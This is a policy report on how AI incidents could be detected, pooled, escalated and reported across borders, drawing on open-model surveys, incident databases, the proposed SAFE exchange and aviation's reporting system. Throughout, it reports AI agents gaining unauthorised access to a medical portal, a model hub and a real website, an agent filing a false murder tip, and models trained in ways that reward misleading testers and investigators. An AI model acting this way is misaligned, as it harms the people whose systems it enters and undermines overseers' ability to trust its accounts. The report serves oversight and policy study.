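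There is no obvious moment to report continuing harm, such as distress among chatbot users, because it doesn't start on a particular day. A service that people use worldwide also always meets the criterion for spread. Authorities would have to treat the harm as a permanent emergency or get used to ignoring it.

### Data, definitions and triggers

Gomez and colleagues trace these faults to three layers that any escalation rule depends on. The data layer covers what each party can observe. The definitions layer covers what counts as an incident, which harms matter and how to grade them. The trigger layer uses both to determine what happens next. A well-designed trigger is useless if nobody has defined what it measures, or if the person applying it can't see the evidence.

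Developers are almost the only people who can see the early signs of most types of AI incident, and they have the least incentive to report them. But pooling all the developers' records would not have exposed the Russian campaign, because three of its four incidents left no meaningful trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and outside auditors found the links.

The definitions have gaps too. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's severity scale, designed to classify incidents after they happen, has no good measure of psychological harm. It also gives images of children the same score as images of adults, although nearly 10% of the Grok images that investigators recovered showed minors in sexual situations. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend starting with imperfect working definitions and a map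 of who can see what at each stage of an incident.

### Escalating on an abnormal change

For continuing harm, Gomez and colleagues borrow a method from finance. Banks expect some fraud every week and escalate when losses rise above an agreed range. AI companies could likewise report an unusual rise in a harm they already monitor.

Testing escalation criteria against past incidents requires common measurements. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed signs of serious mental distress. Anthropic found severe potential for "disempowerment", such as a distorted view of reality, in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. These figures use different units, people and conversations, and describe different problems, so nobody can tell from them which company's users are worse off. Gomez and colleagues want companies to standardise the categories, measure them continuously and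 only then set limits.

The choice of baseline also affects which increases trigger escalation. Suppose companies must escalate when a rate rises by 20% in a month. A rate that grows by 2% a month never triggers the rule, although it doubles in about three years. Comparing each month with a fixed starting level would trigger it after ten months. The number of people in distress can also grow while the rate stays constant, because twice as many users at 0.07% means twice as many people in distress. And a rule based on abnormal change treats the level of harm at the start of measurement as acceptable, even if nobody has decided that it was tolerable.

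### Fifteen events that nobody escalates

Patterns are harder to see when the evidence is divided among organisations. Suppose five hosts offer the same tampered model, and each learns of three harmful events the model caused, with no overlap between hosts. If each host's rule is to escalate at ten events, none of them escalates, even though there have been fifteen events in total and every host has followed its rule correctly.

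If every host lowered its threshold to three complaints, they would catch the tampered model along with many harmless ones. Suppose the five hosts also carry 100 harmless models, and each host receives, at random, an average of one unrelated complaint a month about each model. In a typical month, about 34 of the harmless models would reach three complaints at at least one host. If the hosts instead added their complaints together and escalated at ten, they would still catch the tampered model, but only about 3 harmless models would reach the threshold.

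To pool their counts, the hosts need several things:

- **Reports from below the threshold.** Hosts have to share single events, which most reporting rules don't require.
- **A common label for the cause.** A fingerprint of the model file would work for exact copies, but retraining the model changes the fingerprint and splits the count.
- **A check for duplicates.** If some victims complain to two hosts, fifteen reports might describe only nine events.
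- **An agreed period.** If the fifteen events come six days apart, a 30-day count never goes above five, while a 90-day count reaches fifteen.
- **Somebody to keep the total.** That body also needs a duty to act on it.

Gomez and colleagues avoid part of the timing problem by linking each incident to the one before it, which keeps a steady series together however long it lasts, but one long gap still splits the series. In the Russian case the links emerged months or years later, and the framework cannot reopen a period that has expired. They also conclude that only a central body with data from many companies could recognise patterns across different models or uses. Such a body could work with event counts and file fingerprints, without seeing customers' conversations.

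The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already has a rule on repeated incidents at banks and other financial firms. According to Gomez and colleagues, a firm must group related computer incidents that share a cause and fall within a rolling six-month period, then judge their combined impact. Several small failures can therefore together count as a "major" incident, for which the thresholds include effects on more than 100,000 clients and disruption lasting more than 24 hours.

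DORA's grouping rule would not solve the hosts' problem, however, because it makes each firm add up its own incidents, and each host has only three. The rule does show that a legal duty to look for common causes is workable, at least among firms that regulators can identify.

### How much ten cases can establish

A test on paper can find faults in a rule with little effort before anyone relies on it, and this one found many. It is much weaker evidence that the rule works, because Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and classified them, knowing how most had turned out. They accept that other assessors might disagree, and suggest exercises with participants from several kinds of organisation.

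The test barely checked for false alarms. The questions about cause and scope ruled out all three of the discarded incidents. The seven incidents that passed those questions all ended in an escalation or an alert, so the test did not show that the other six questions can rule out an incident.

The question about spread looks especially permissive, because any confirmed harm in two countries, however slight, is enough to escalate. A chatbot that gave bad refund advice to one customer in France and another in Belgium could qualify. The open Moltbook database exposed about 35,000 email addresses, very probably from several countries, so a strict assessor might have escalated that case too.

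When most incidents are minor, even a small error rate can make most escalations false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 incidents occur in a year and ten need an international response. A rule that catches all ten but wrongly escalates 5% of the rest produces about 60 escalations, of which five in six are false alarms. Officials who receive them may soon stop reading them carefully. Three incidents that were easy to rule out are not enough to show whether the framework's error rate is 5% or much higher.

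The breach of the Australian Medicare portal is a fairer test because it happened two months after the framework was finished. Taken alone, it would probably warrant an alert at most, since the OpenAI agent reached only aggregate statistics and file names. But OpenAI's agents began taking data from Hugging Face 22 days later. An assessor who decided that the two intrusions had a common technical cause would group them, find harm in more than one country, and escalate. In August, only OpenAI had the records needed to connect them. The framework also applies only after someone has detected an incident, so it could not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach.

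In a stronger test, independent assessors would apply the criteria to a few hundred incidents, most of them ordinary, using only the information available on the first day of each. Researchers could then measure how often the assessors agreed and how many false alarms they raised.

### Who would receive an escalation

Gomez and colleagues do not settle which institution would receive an escalated incident. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) proposes giving national AI safety institutes formal powers to respond to crises, with the triggers agreed in advance. These institutes today mostly advise and monitor. After a 2025 roundtable in Athens, The Future Society (2026) listed response capacity that exists "on paper only" as one of the main problems.

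The Grok images show how little of the response to an incident happens automatically. Regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations, but Just Security judges that the global response still failed, even though the case should have been easy because no country protects child sexual abuse material as free expression.

Health and nuclear safety have treaties that name a recipient. The two AI arrangements of autumn 2026 are much looser.

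| Arrangement | Who is bound | What they must do | Who receives the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | 196 countries | Report certain diseases, and other events that may become international emergencies, within 24 hours of assessing them | World Health Organization (WHO) |
| 1986 convention on nuclear accidents | Countries that have joined | Report at once any accident that may send significant radiation into another country | Countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency |
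| US–China channel, September 2026 | Nobody yet | No stated duty to report | The other government, through an unnamed agency |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nobody legally | Signatories promise better early warnings and notice of serious incidents | Not settled |

The health rules solve two of the problems that Gomez and colleagues found. Countries must report even a single case of smallpox, or of a few other diseases such as SARS, however mild it seems, and officials need not confirm the cause of an outbreak before reporting it. Countries also report each year on 15 aspects of their ability to respond, so the WHO can see in advance which of them may need help. Gomez and colleagues want a similar survey for AI, because an assessor has no time during an incident to find out whether a country can cope.

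Both treaties require the government where the event happens to report it, which makes sense for a reactor accident or an outbreak. An AI incident may involve a developer in one country, a server in another and a victim in a third. The Medicare incident happened in Australia, but the Australian government had not noticed it. An AI treaty would have to specify which government reports, and give that government a way to learn what its companies know.

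*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, which agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and to hold further talks by November. According to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it.

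Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, saw an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at the Medicare portal would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

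Triolo added that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Each government can share over a hotline only what it has found out. China has at least some guidance on emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a guide for generative AI services that a national standards committee issued in September 2025. The United States still has no clear federal rule of this kind.

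The Paris Call brings in companies, which have the evidence that governments lack. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. (Some reports also count Japan as a supporter.)

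ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. Signatories promise to strengthen early warnings and notices of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control, and to study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Developers promise to have ways to halt their systems, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement set no timetable or penalties.

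Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the declaration's text but told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). The declaration also sets no deadline that could have shortened the 29 days OpenAI took to notify Australia.

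## Observation of open models, independent hosts and public incident records

In most of the cases from 2026, the decisive evidence was in a developer's logs. Once people download a model and run it themselves, the developer has no logs to search. Researchers have tried to fill this gap with public evidence, such as tools that programmers publish for agents, servers reachable on the open internet, and agents' posts on websites.

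### Counting tools, servers and agents from outside

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted the tools that programmers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery for MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside tools. A language model removed documentation and unrelated code, helping to reduce 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The model also sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. Human experts who checked a sample agreed with this sorting 81% of the time.

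The supply of such tools grew 36-fold in 13 months, from about 4,900 in January 2025. Tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the whole period. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The download figures cover only a fifth of the servers and count installations rather than uses. Stein also had to treat each installation as one use of every tool on the server. The 65% therefore describes what people equipped their agents to do, which may differ from what the agents did. Matias and Zhang's statement that half of downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments appears to rest on this study, which counted downloads of tools, not agents. Human experts agreed with the model's label for such environments only 72% of the time.

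Watching tools may also become less informative. A tool that sends cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but an agent can use a web browser for almost anything. Stein warns that the method will stop working altogether if agents start building their own tools as needed.

*Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reported a later count by Island, which sells security software. Island's researchers scanned 475,865 tools in 33,563 server builds and found possible security problems, none of them confirmed vulnerabilities, in 49% of the builds. A registry's staff would have about 12,000 builds to check even if they looked only at the 36% of builds that matched a rule marked for priority review.

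Ollama is a free program for running AI models on one's own computer. Normally only that computer can reach the model, but owners can open it to the internet, on purpose or by mistake. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys searched for computers opened this way over 293 days, mostly in 2025, and found 175,108 in 130 countries. Nearly half offered models that could use tools. According to Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), the researchers could read the instructions given to about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harm.

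About 13% of the computers accounted for 76% of the sightings, while 36% appeared only once. These figures mostly reflect how long each computer stayed online, not how much anyone used it. The scan also missed every model whose owner kept it private, as a careful criminal would, so the 7.5% can't be used to estimate how often people misuse downloaded models.

The researchers couldn't identify the network type of 16–19% of the computers, depending on the method. SentinelLABS calls nearly a fifth of the infrastructure anonymous. That figure is probably too low, because knowing that a computer is on a home internet connection doesn't identify the customer.

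The computers belonged to thousands of people, but most ran models from the same few families. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 ranked first, second and third by every count the researchers made. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion", in which responsibility is spread among many small operators while all of them depend on a few laboratories. A flaw in one popular model could affect a large share of these computers at once. Whoever finds the flaw needs to warn only a few developers, but those developers can't make anyone install the fix.

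### Moltbook

Public counts of agents can be misleading, as they were on Moltbook, the social network for agents that opened in late January 2026. Its 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people. Wiz, the security company that found the site's open database on 31 January, adds in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a simple script. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 of the agents, or 12%, had posted or commented.

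Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts from the site's first 61 days. About 63% were short pieces of code or commands for creating and claiming cryptocurrency tokens. Fewer than 4% of the agents that posted produced both these and ordinary text. An observer who measured agent activity by the number of posts would mainly have counted posts for creating and claiming tokens.

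In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to identify which agents acted on their own. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at a steady rhythm, while one whose owner keeps prompting it should post erratically. For each of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in a fortnight, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. About 15% of the accounts scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and about 55% scored above 1, which Li classed as human-influenced. The rest fell in between.

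This method is fragile. Moltbook was offline for 44 hours during that fortnight. An agent that posted exactly every four hours and missed only the outage would score about 1.02, so it would count as human-influenced unless the calculation left out that gap. The scores were also unrelated to how promotional an account's posts were or to its owner's profile. Li infers that the signals measure different things, but this also means that neither post content nor owner profile confirms the timing method. Li's main evidence is that erratic accounts came back first when the site reopened. But owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, so this may only show which owners were paying attention.

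Timing was more convincing evidence of coordination. Li found four accounts that produced 32% of all comments and acted within a second of one another. Their share fell to 0.5% after the site's operators intervened.

Moltbook's operators could do this because all the posts passed through one company's computers. They could also close the site and cancel every agent's password. Wiz contacted the site's maintainer by direct message, and the last known security hole was closed a little over three hours later. But the operators controlled only the site, so an agent that lost access could keep working elsewhere.

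### Open models in attacks

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on a company network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Open models had lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the results may not carry over to well-protected organisations.

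The lag matters for incident reporting. If a closed model turns out to be good at a new kind of attack, its developer can suspend customers while others prepare. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives the example of Anthropic, which banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. On AISI's figures, defenders may have only four to seven months before people can run a similarly capable hacking model with nobody watching. (AISI cautions that open models may not match the largest recent advances so quickly.)

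There is also some direct evidence of attacks. Matias and Zhang report that in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) and change its strategy as it spread. Punto Informatico's *Agente AI con DeepSeek usato per colpire server vulnerabili* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks caught an attacker using a DeepSeek model to run a free agent program. The agent chose its own targets and tried to break into servers within minutes, but the attempts the article describes failed.

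A single failed campaign is weak evidence of how common such attacks are. Victims see an intruder's traffic but usually can't tell which model produced it, if any did. Police may therefore record successful attacks with downloaded models as ordinary hacking. The same openness helps defenders, as more than 70 companies argued in a letter to policymakers in July. Hugging Face's own investigators had relied on an open model that month.

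### What hubs, clouds and payment services can withdraw

Several kinds of companies provide services to people who run their own models, and each can withdraw something.

| Company | Can see | Can withdraw | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Uploaded files, accounts and download counts | The file and the uploader's account | Every copy already downloaded |
| Cloud company | Who rents a machine, and its network traffic | The machine or its connection | The same model on another machine |
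| Payment service | Who pays whom | Card payments to a website | Free websites and cryptocurrency |
| Domain registrar | Who registered a website's name | The name | The server itself, under another name |

Downloading a model makes a copy of a file with no connection to the hub, so deleting the original does not affect the copies. A developer could add a check that requires permission each time the model starts, but anyone with the weights can run them using software without the check. In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from Hugging Face, and users soon put up a mirror on the same site.

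Cloud companies have more power because they own the machines the models run on. But SentinelLABS found that the largest cloud companies hosted only 32% of the exposed computers. If a model runs on a home computer, there may be no company with the contractual right to stop it.

Payment services can get a hub to change its rules, even though they don't handle the models themselves. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models designed to imitate real people after pressure from its payment providers. People had used many of these models to make sexual images without consent. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

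This partly tests the prediction that when one host removes an activity, about the same volume of it moves elsewhere. Researchers at the University of Oxford had counted nearly 35,000 such models that spring, mostly on Civitai. If the two counts cover roughly the same kind of model, journalists were able to find about one in seven that had reappeared. The ban would then have greatly reduced the public supply, although nobody can count the copies that people kept or exchanged in private.

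### Training spread across many computers

Developers usually train large models in data centres, where at least the building's owner knows that a large job is running. Some projects instead divide the work among computers belonging to different people. Prime Intellect, an American company, trained a model called INTELLECT-1 this way in late 2024, using computers lent by thirty independent contributors on three continents, who joined and left as they liked. The model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. By a standard rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), that took about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1,700 times fewer than the 10^26 at which the American reporting laws begin to apply.

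The project had some oversight. A single company chose the data and organised the run, and the public could follow its progress on a website. For INTELLECT-2 in 2025, Prime Intellect let strangers contribute and checked whether each of them had run the right model. Such checks catch cheating and faulty computers, but they don't test whether the finished model is dangerous.

A contributor who saw something worrying could leave, but the others would carry on. If no company organised the training run, it would be unclear who had to report an incident. California's law covers anybody who trains a frontier model or initiates its training, which would include an organiser but perhaps not a volunteer who supplied 1% of the computing. There is almost no evidence on how such projects would handle an incident, and none of the well-documented projects has come close to the frontier.

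### Social media servers run by volunteers

People have much more experience with social media that has no central owner. Mastodon is free software that lets anybody run a small social network, known as a server, which exchanges posts with thousands of others. Each server's administrator sets its rules and can delete posts or ban users there. An administrator who objects to what happens on another server can cut the link to it, so that users of the two servers no longer see each other's posts.

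In 2019 Gab, a social network popular with the far right, switched to Mastodon's software. Mastodon's developers couldn't take the software back, just as a developer can't recall a downloaded model. But many administrators of other Mastodon servers cut their links to Gab, and some phone app makers blocked it. Gab kept operating, largely isolated from the other servers.

Cutting links could work similarly on agents, because they need websites, tools and other agents to do most things. Registries and marketplaces could refuse to deal with an operator whose agents cause trouble, though this would work only if the operator couldn't return under a false identity. Cutting links would do little against someone who uses a downloaded model without outside services, for example to write fraudulent letters.

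No administrator can examine thousands of servers, so many import blocklists that others have compiled. These lists spread warnings quickly and without a central authority, but they also spread mistakes. People on a wrongly listed server can lose their contacts on hundreds of other servers without knowing where to appeal. Some blocklists include a server only once several trusted administrators have blocked it. This is a sensible precaution if the administrators judged the server separately, but if they copied each other's lists, their blocks may all reflect one person's opinion.

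Mastodon's greatest failure has been in child safety. For *Child Safety on Federated Social Media* (2023), David Thiel and Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory spent two days scanning about 325,000 public posts on 25 of the largest servers with software that recognises known images of child sexual abuse. They found 112 matches, the first within about five minutes. The large commercial networks run this kind of software routinely, but most Mastodon administrators had no easy way to do so.

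The study also described a server called mastodon.xyz, whose only administrator moderated it in his spare time, so reports could wait for days. He removed the abusive material, but the company responsible for the server's web address suspended the address anyway, cutting off all the users until he could reach somebody to restore it. Oversight of small AI hosts could easily be divided in the same way, between a volunteer who has the right information but too little time and a company that can act at once but can't remove one item without cutting off the whole service.

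The non-profit IFTAS later built a shared service that checked images for volunteer-run servers, but had to close it in 2025 because it ran out of money. In February of that year, technology companies and foundations launched ROOST, which develops free safety tools that small operators can use. Free software lowers the cost of detection, but someone still has to review the alerts and report what they find.

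### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, mostly links to news articles. Editors decide whether an event qualifies, group articles about the same event into one incident, and label features such as the type of harm and the technology involved. The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. Its software searches a large international collection of news and uses language models to identify and classify events, separating incidents that caused harm from hazards that could have.

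Editors still face hard decisions about incidents that don't fit the format of a single event with a date and a victim. Kevin Paeth and colleagues found many of these when they reviewed more than 750 incidents for *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Articles about the incidents also often left out technical details, such as which model was involved. The model's identity may be the most important fact for someone who wants to trace several incidents to the same downloaded file.

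News coverage strongly affects what public incident databases contain. Journalists are more likely to write about famous companies, celebrities and strange behaviour than about a small hotel's lost bookings. Suppose that well-known companies' systems and downloaded models each cause 1,000 incidents in a year, and that the press covers 50% of the first group and 2% of the second. A database would contain 500 incidents from the companies' systems and 20 from downloaded models. A reader might conclude that the companies' systems caused 96% of the incidents, when they caused half. A rise in the yearly total could mean that AI is causing more harm or that editors have become more interested in AI.

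The databases are still useful for finding examples and for checking whether an escalation rule would have covered them. They also have some influence on developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says that companies signing the EU's code of practice must watch news reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, and give outsiders a clear way to report them. That could alert a company to something its own monitors missed, but a database compiled from the news repeats much of the evidence the company already gets from news reports.

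### Reports from researchers and the public

Outside researchers can look for flaws before anybody is hurt, and with an open model they don't need the developer's permission. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman, Ruth Appel and colleagues, argues that AI lacks the arrangements that let software researchers report what they find. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and rules of conduct for researchers. It also calls on developers to accept reports about a wide range of flaws and to promise not to sue people who follow the rules.

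The last proposal from Longpre and colleagues deals most directly with decentralised AI. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so a report to one developer leaves the rest exposed. They want a coordination centre to pass each report to everybody it concerns. For an open model, that could include the developer, the hubs that store it and the companies that run it for customers. The centre could warn them all on the same day, but it couldn't reach people who had downloaded the model anonymously.

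Researchers will miss harms that appear only in everyday use. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory reports of certain incidents by organisations, voluntary reports of others, and reports from members of the public about what happened to them. In the invented hotel case, the only likely report from the hotel was one from a member of the public, and it would have been useful only if somebody compared it with those from the other eleven.

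*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, lists seven choices that anyone designing such a system has to make. The second column of the table applies each choice to downloaded models.

| Choice | Difficulty when people run their own copies |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the system | Officials can learn from an anonymous report, but can't punish an operator they can't find |
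| Who reports, and to whom | The developer sees nothing, so hosts, deployers and victims have to report |
| Which types of incident | Victims may not know which model was involved, or that it was AI |
| Actual harm or near misses | Usually only the deployer sees a near miss |
| Mandatory or voluntary | A duty is enforceable against a cloud company, but hardly against a hobbyist |
| Whether reporters can stay anonymous | Anonymity encourages hobbyists to report, but makes it hard to ask them for logs |
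| What happens afterwards | Somebody has to warn hubs and other hosts as well as file the report |

### Duties along the supply chain

Matias and Zhang argued for wider reporting in an October 2026 memo on New York's RAISE Act. They first object to basing the duty to report on how much computing power was used to train a model. A small model that can spend money and act without supervision may be riskier than a larger one that only answers questions, so they would consider an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it works. Stein's count of payment tools shows that outsiders can measure some of these factors.

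They also argue that open weights prevent developers from seeing incidents, so reporting should cover everybody between the developer and the user. For example, a hub could report a tampered file, a cloud company could report an agent attacking neighbouring systems, and a deployer could report what its own agent did. None of them would need to understand the whole incident if somebody could match the reports.

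More reports would not guarantee better information. Matias and Zhang note that no agreed standards exist for describing or analysing AI incidents. They also warn that training rewards some models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. Investigators would therefore need to check an agent's own explanation of an incident against independent logs. Because New York's law gives some parties reasons to avoid reporting, Matias and Zhang want the state to make reporting less burdensome and to require clear disclosure of conflicts of interest. The volunteer's dilemma supports making reporting less burdensome.

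The difficulty is greatest at the end of the chain, where a host may be one person with a home computer. In Britain, the person who ran about 300 small online forums announced in December 2024 that the forums would close before the Online Safety Act's duties took effect, because the personal risk was too high. Volunteers later kept the best known of them going. Many AI hosts could instead stay online without telling anyone.

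Some existing laws impose lighter duties. American online services must report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but don't have to search for it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires every hosting service, however small, to let people report illegal content, but exempts small companies from many heavier duties. An AI law could require small hosts to report serious incidents they know about, while requiring hubs, registries and cloud companies to look for them.

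Even a light duty requires someone to tell the host about it. Lawmakers could place part of the duty on internet providers, which know their customers' names and addresses. When researchers find an exposed or misbehaving model on a home connection, the provider could forward their warning without telling them who the customer is. The owner might have made a mistake in the settings and be glad to fix it. An owner who ignored the warning could keep using the model offline even if the provider cut the connection.

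## The record of shared reporting in aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and cybersecurity

Hosts, cloud companies and deployers could also report incidents to each other without waiting for a law. On 4 August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), an organisation to receive such reports. Airlines, nuclear plants, chemical companies and security teams have run similar schemes for decades, with very uneven results.

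### The proposed exchange

SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia launched in July, days after the Hugging Face intrusion. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face helped write the first draft.

Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists the proposed members, including model developers, deployers, business customers, independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that provide hosting, cloud computing, tools or testing. Most of these groups have no duty to report under the American state laws. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*.

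Members would report any case in which an AI system entered or exploited someone else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A company would therefore have to report an event even if its agent had believed the target was simulated, as Irregular's agent seems to have believed when it attacked a real website.

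Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give the proposed deadlines.

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the affected organisation |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers whose data was credibly exposed |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes preliminary facts, where security, law and the investigation allow |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

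Members would also preserve prompts, tool calls, credentials, human approvals, the versions of the model and its safeguards, and a full timeline. Reviewers would check whether a supplier had undermined a safety control, for example by connecting a supposedly offline test to the internet. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend remedies, such as blocking all unapproved network connections. It could also publish tests and detection rules for others to reuse.

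In the Medicare case, if these deadlines run from discovery, a SAFE member in OpenAI's position would have had to report to the exchange by 18 August and should have warned Services Australia at about the same time. OpenAI told the agency about three weeks after that date. The false murder tip is harder to classify because Anthropic's agent filled in a public form, which may not count as unauthorised access.

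Neither company belongs to the alliance. In October, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that its more than 100 members did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined to join because he was concerned that people could turn open-weight models into weapons, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. He declined before the SAFE draft appeared, so his decision is weak evidence of Anthropic's view of the reporting rules. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do all back Akrites, a Linux Foundation project that coordinates repairs to open-source software, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*.

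SAFE is still a proposal. Nvidia handed the Open Secure AI Alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September to give it a neutral home, and that month the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments. In October, hundreds of companies were waiting for the foundation to vet them. Neither the alliance nor the foundation has announced that SAFE is taking reports.

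Other plans are no further along. In February, Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that the official knew of no completion date for an AI information-sharing centre that the White House ordered in 2025. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that willing countries start with a small pilot for AI incident reporting and a common set of incident categories (The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a separate standards body, expected by early 2027. If both groups succeed, the developers behind the best-known incidents could be in a different group from Hugging Face, the best-known victim of those incidents.

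### Aviation: why pilots report themselves

SAFE's founders modelled it on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. In December 1974 an airliner's crew misread their instructions while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly avoided crashing. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn pilots at other airlines.

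The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first tried to collect safety reports itself. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's analysts read each report, may phone the reporter for details, and then remove names and other identifying information. They return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, stamped with the date, as proof of filing.

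That proof is valuable because of a promise by the FAA. If the FAA later finds that the reporter broke a rule, it can record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspension, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve an accident, a crime or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person filed the report within ten days.

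Under its rules, the FAA also cannot use the report itself as evidence, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It can still act on other evidence, such as radar recordings.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using the system. A second radio call drowned out part of an instruction, so Accascina heard permission to enter restricted airspace when the controller had said to stay out. Nothing happened, but the same confusion could have killed someone on a busier day.

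The immunity encourages reporting only because someone else might discover the mistake. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the FAA will discover a mistake and impose a 60-day suspension. Filing a report then takes half an hour and saves an average of six days' suspension. If the chance were one in 1,000, it would save about an hour and a half. An AI company is often closer to the second case, because only its own logs show what its agent did. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores similarly notes that air traffic controllers can see aircraft without a report, while an AI oversight body depends on what developers choose to disclose. Companies would therefore gain more from a safe harbour for AI if auditors were also searching their logs.

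The security company Mitiga says NASA has received roughly 2 million reports. This is good evidence that people use the reporting system, but not that it prevents accidents. Flying became much safer over the same decades for many reasons, including better aircraft and cockpit warning systems, and no comparable country made all the same changes without a reporting system. NASA also warns against using the reports to estimate how often a type of event happens, since nobody knows how many people don't report.

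Even when plenty of data is available, regulators may not act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found that helicopters and airliners had already come close together near the airport 15,214 times in just over three years. In January 2026 the board concluded that the FAA had failed to act on the information it had.

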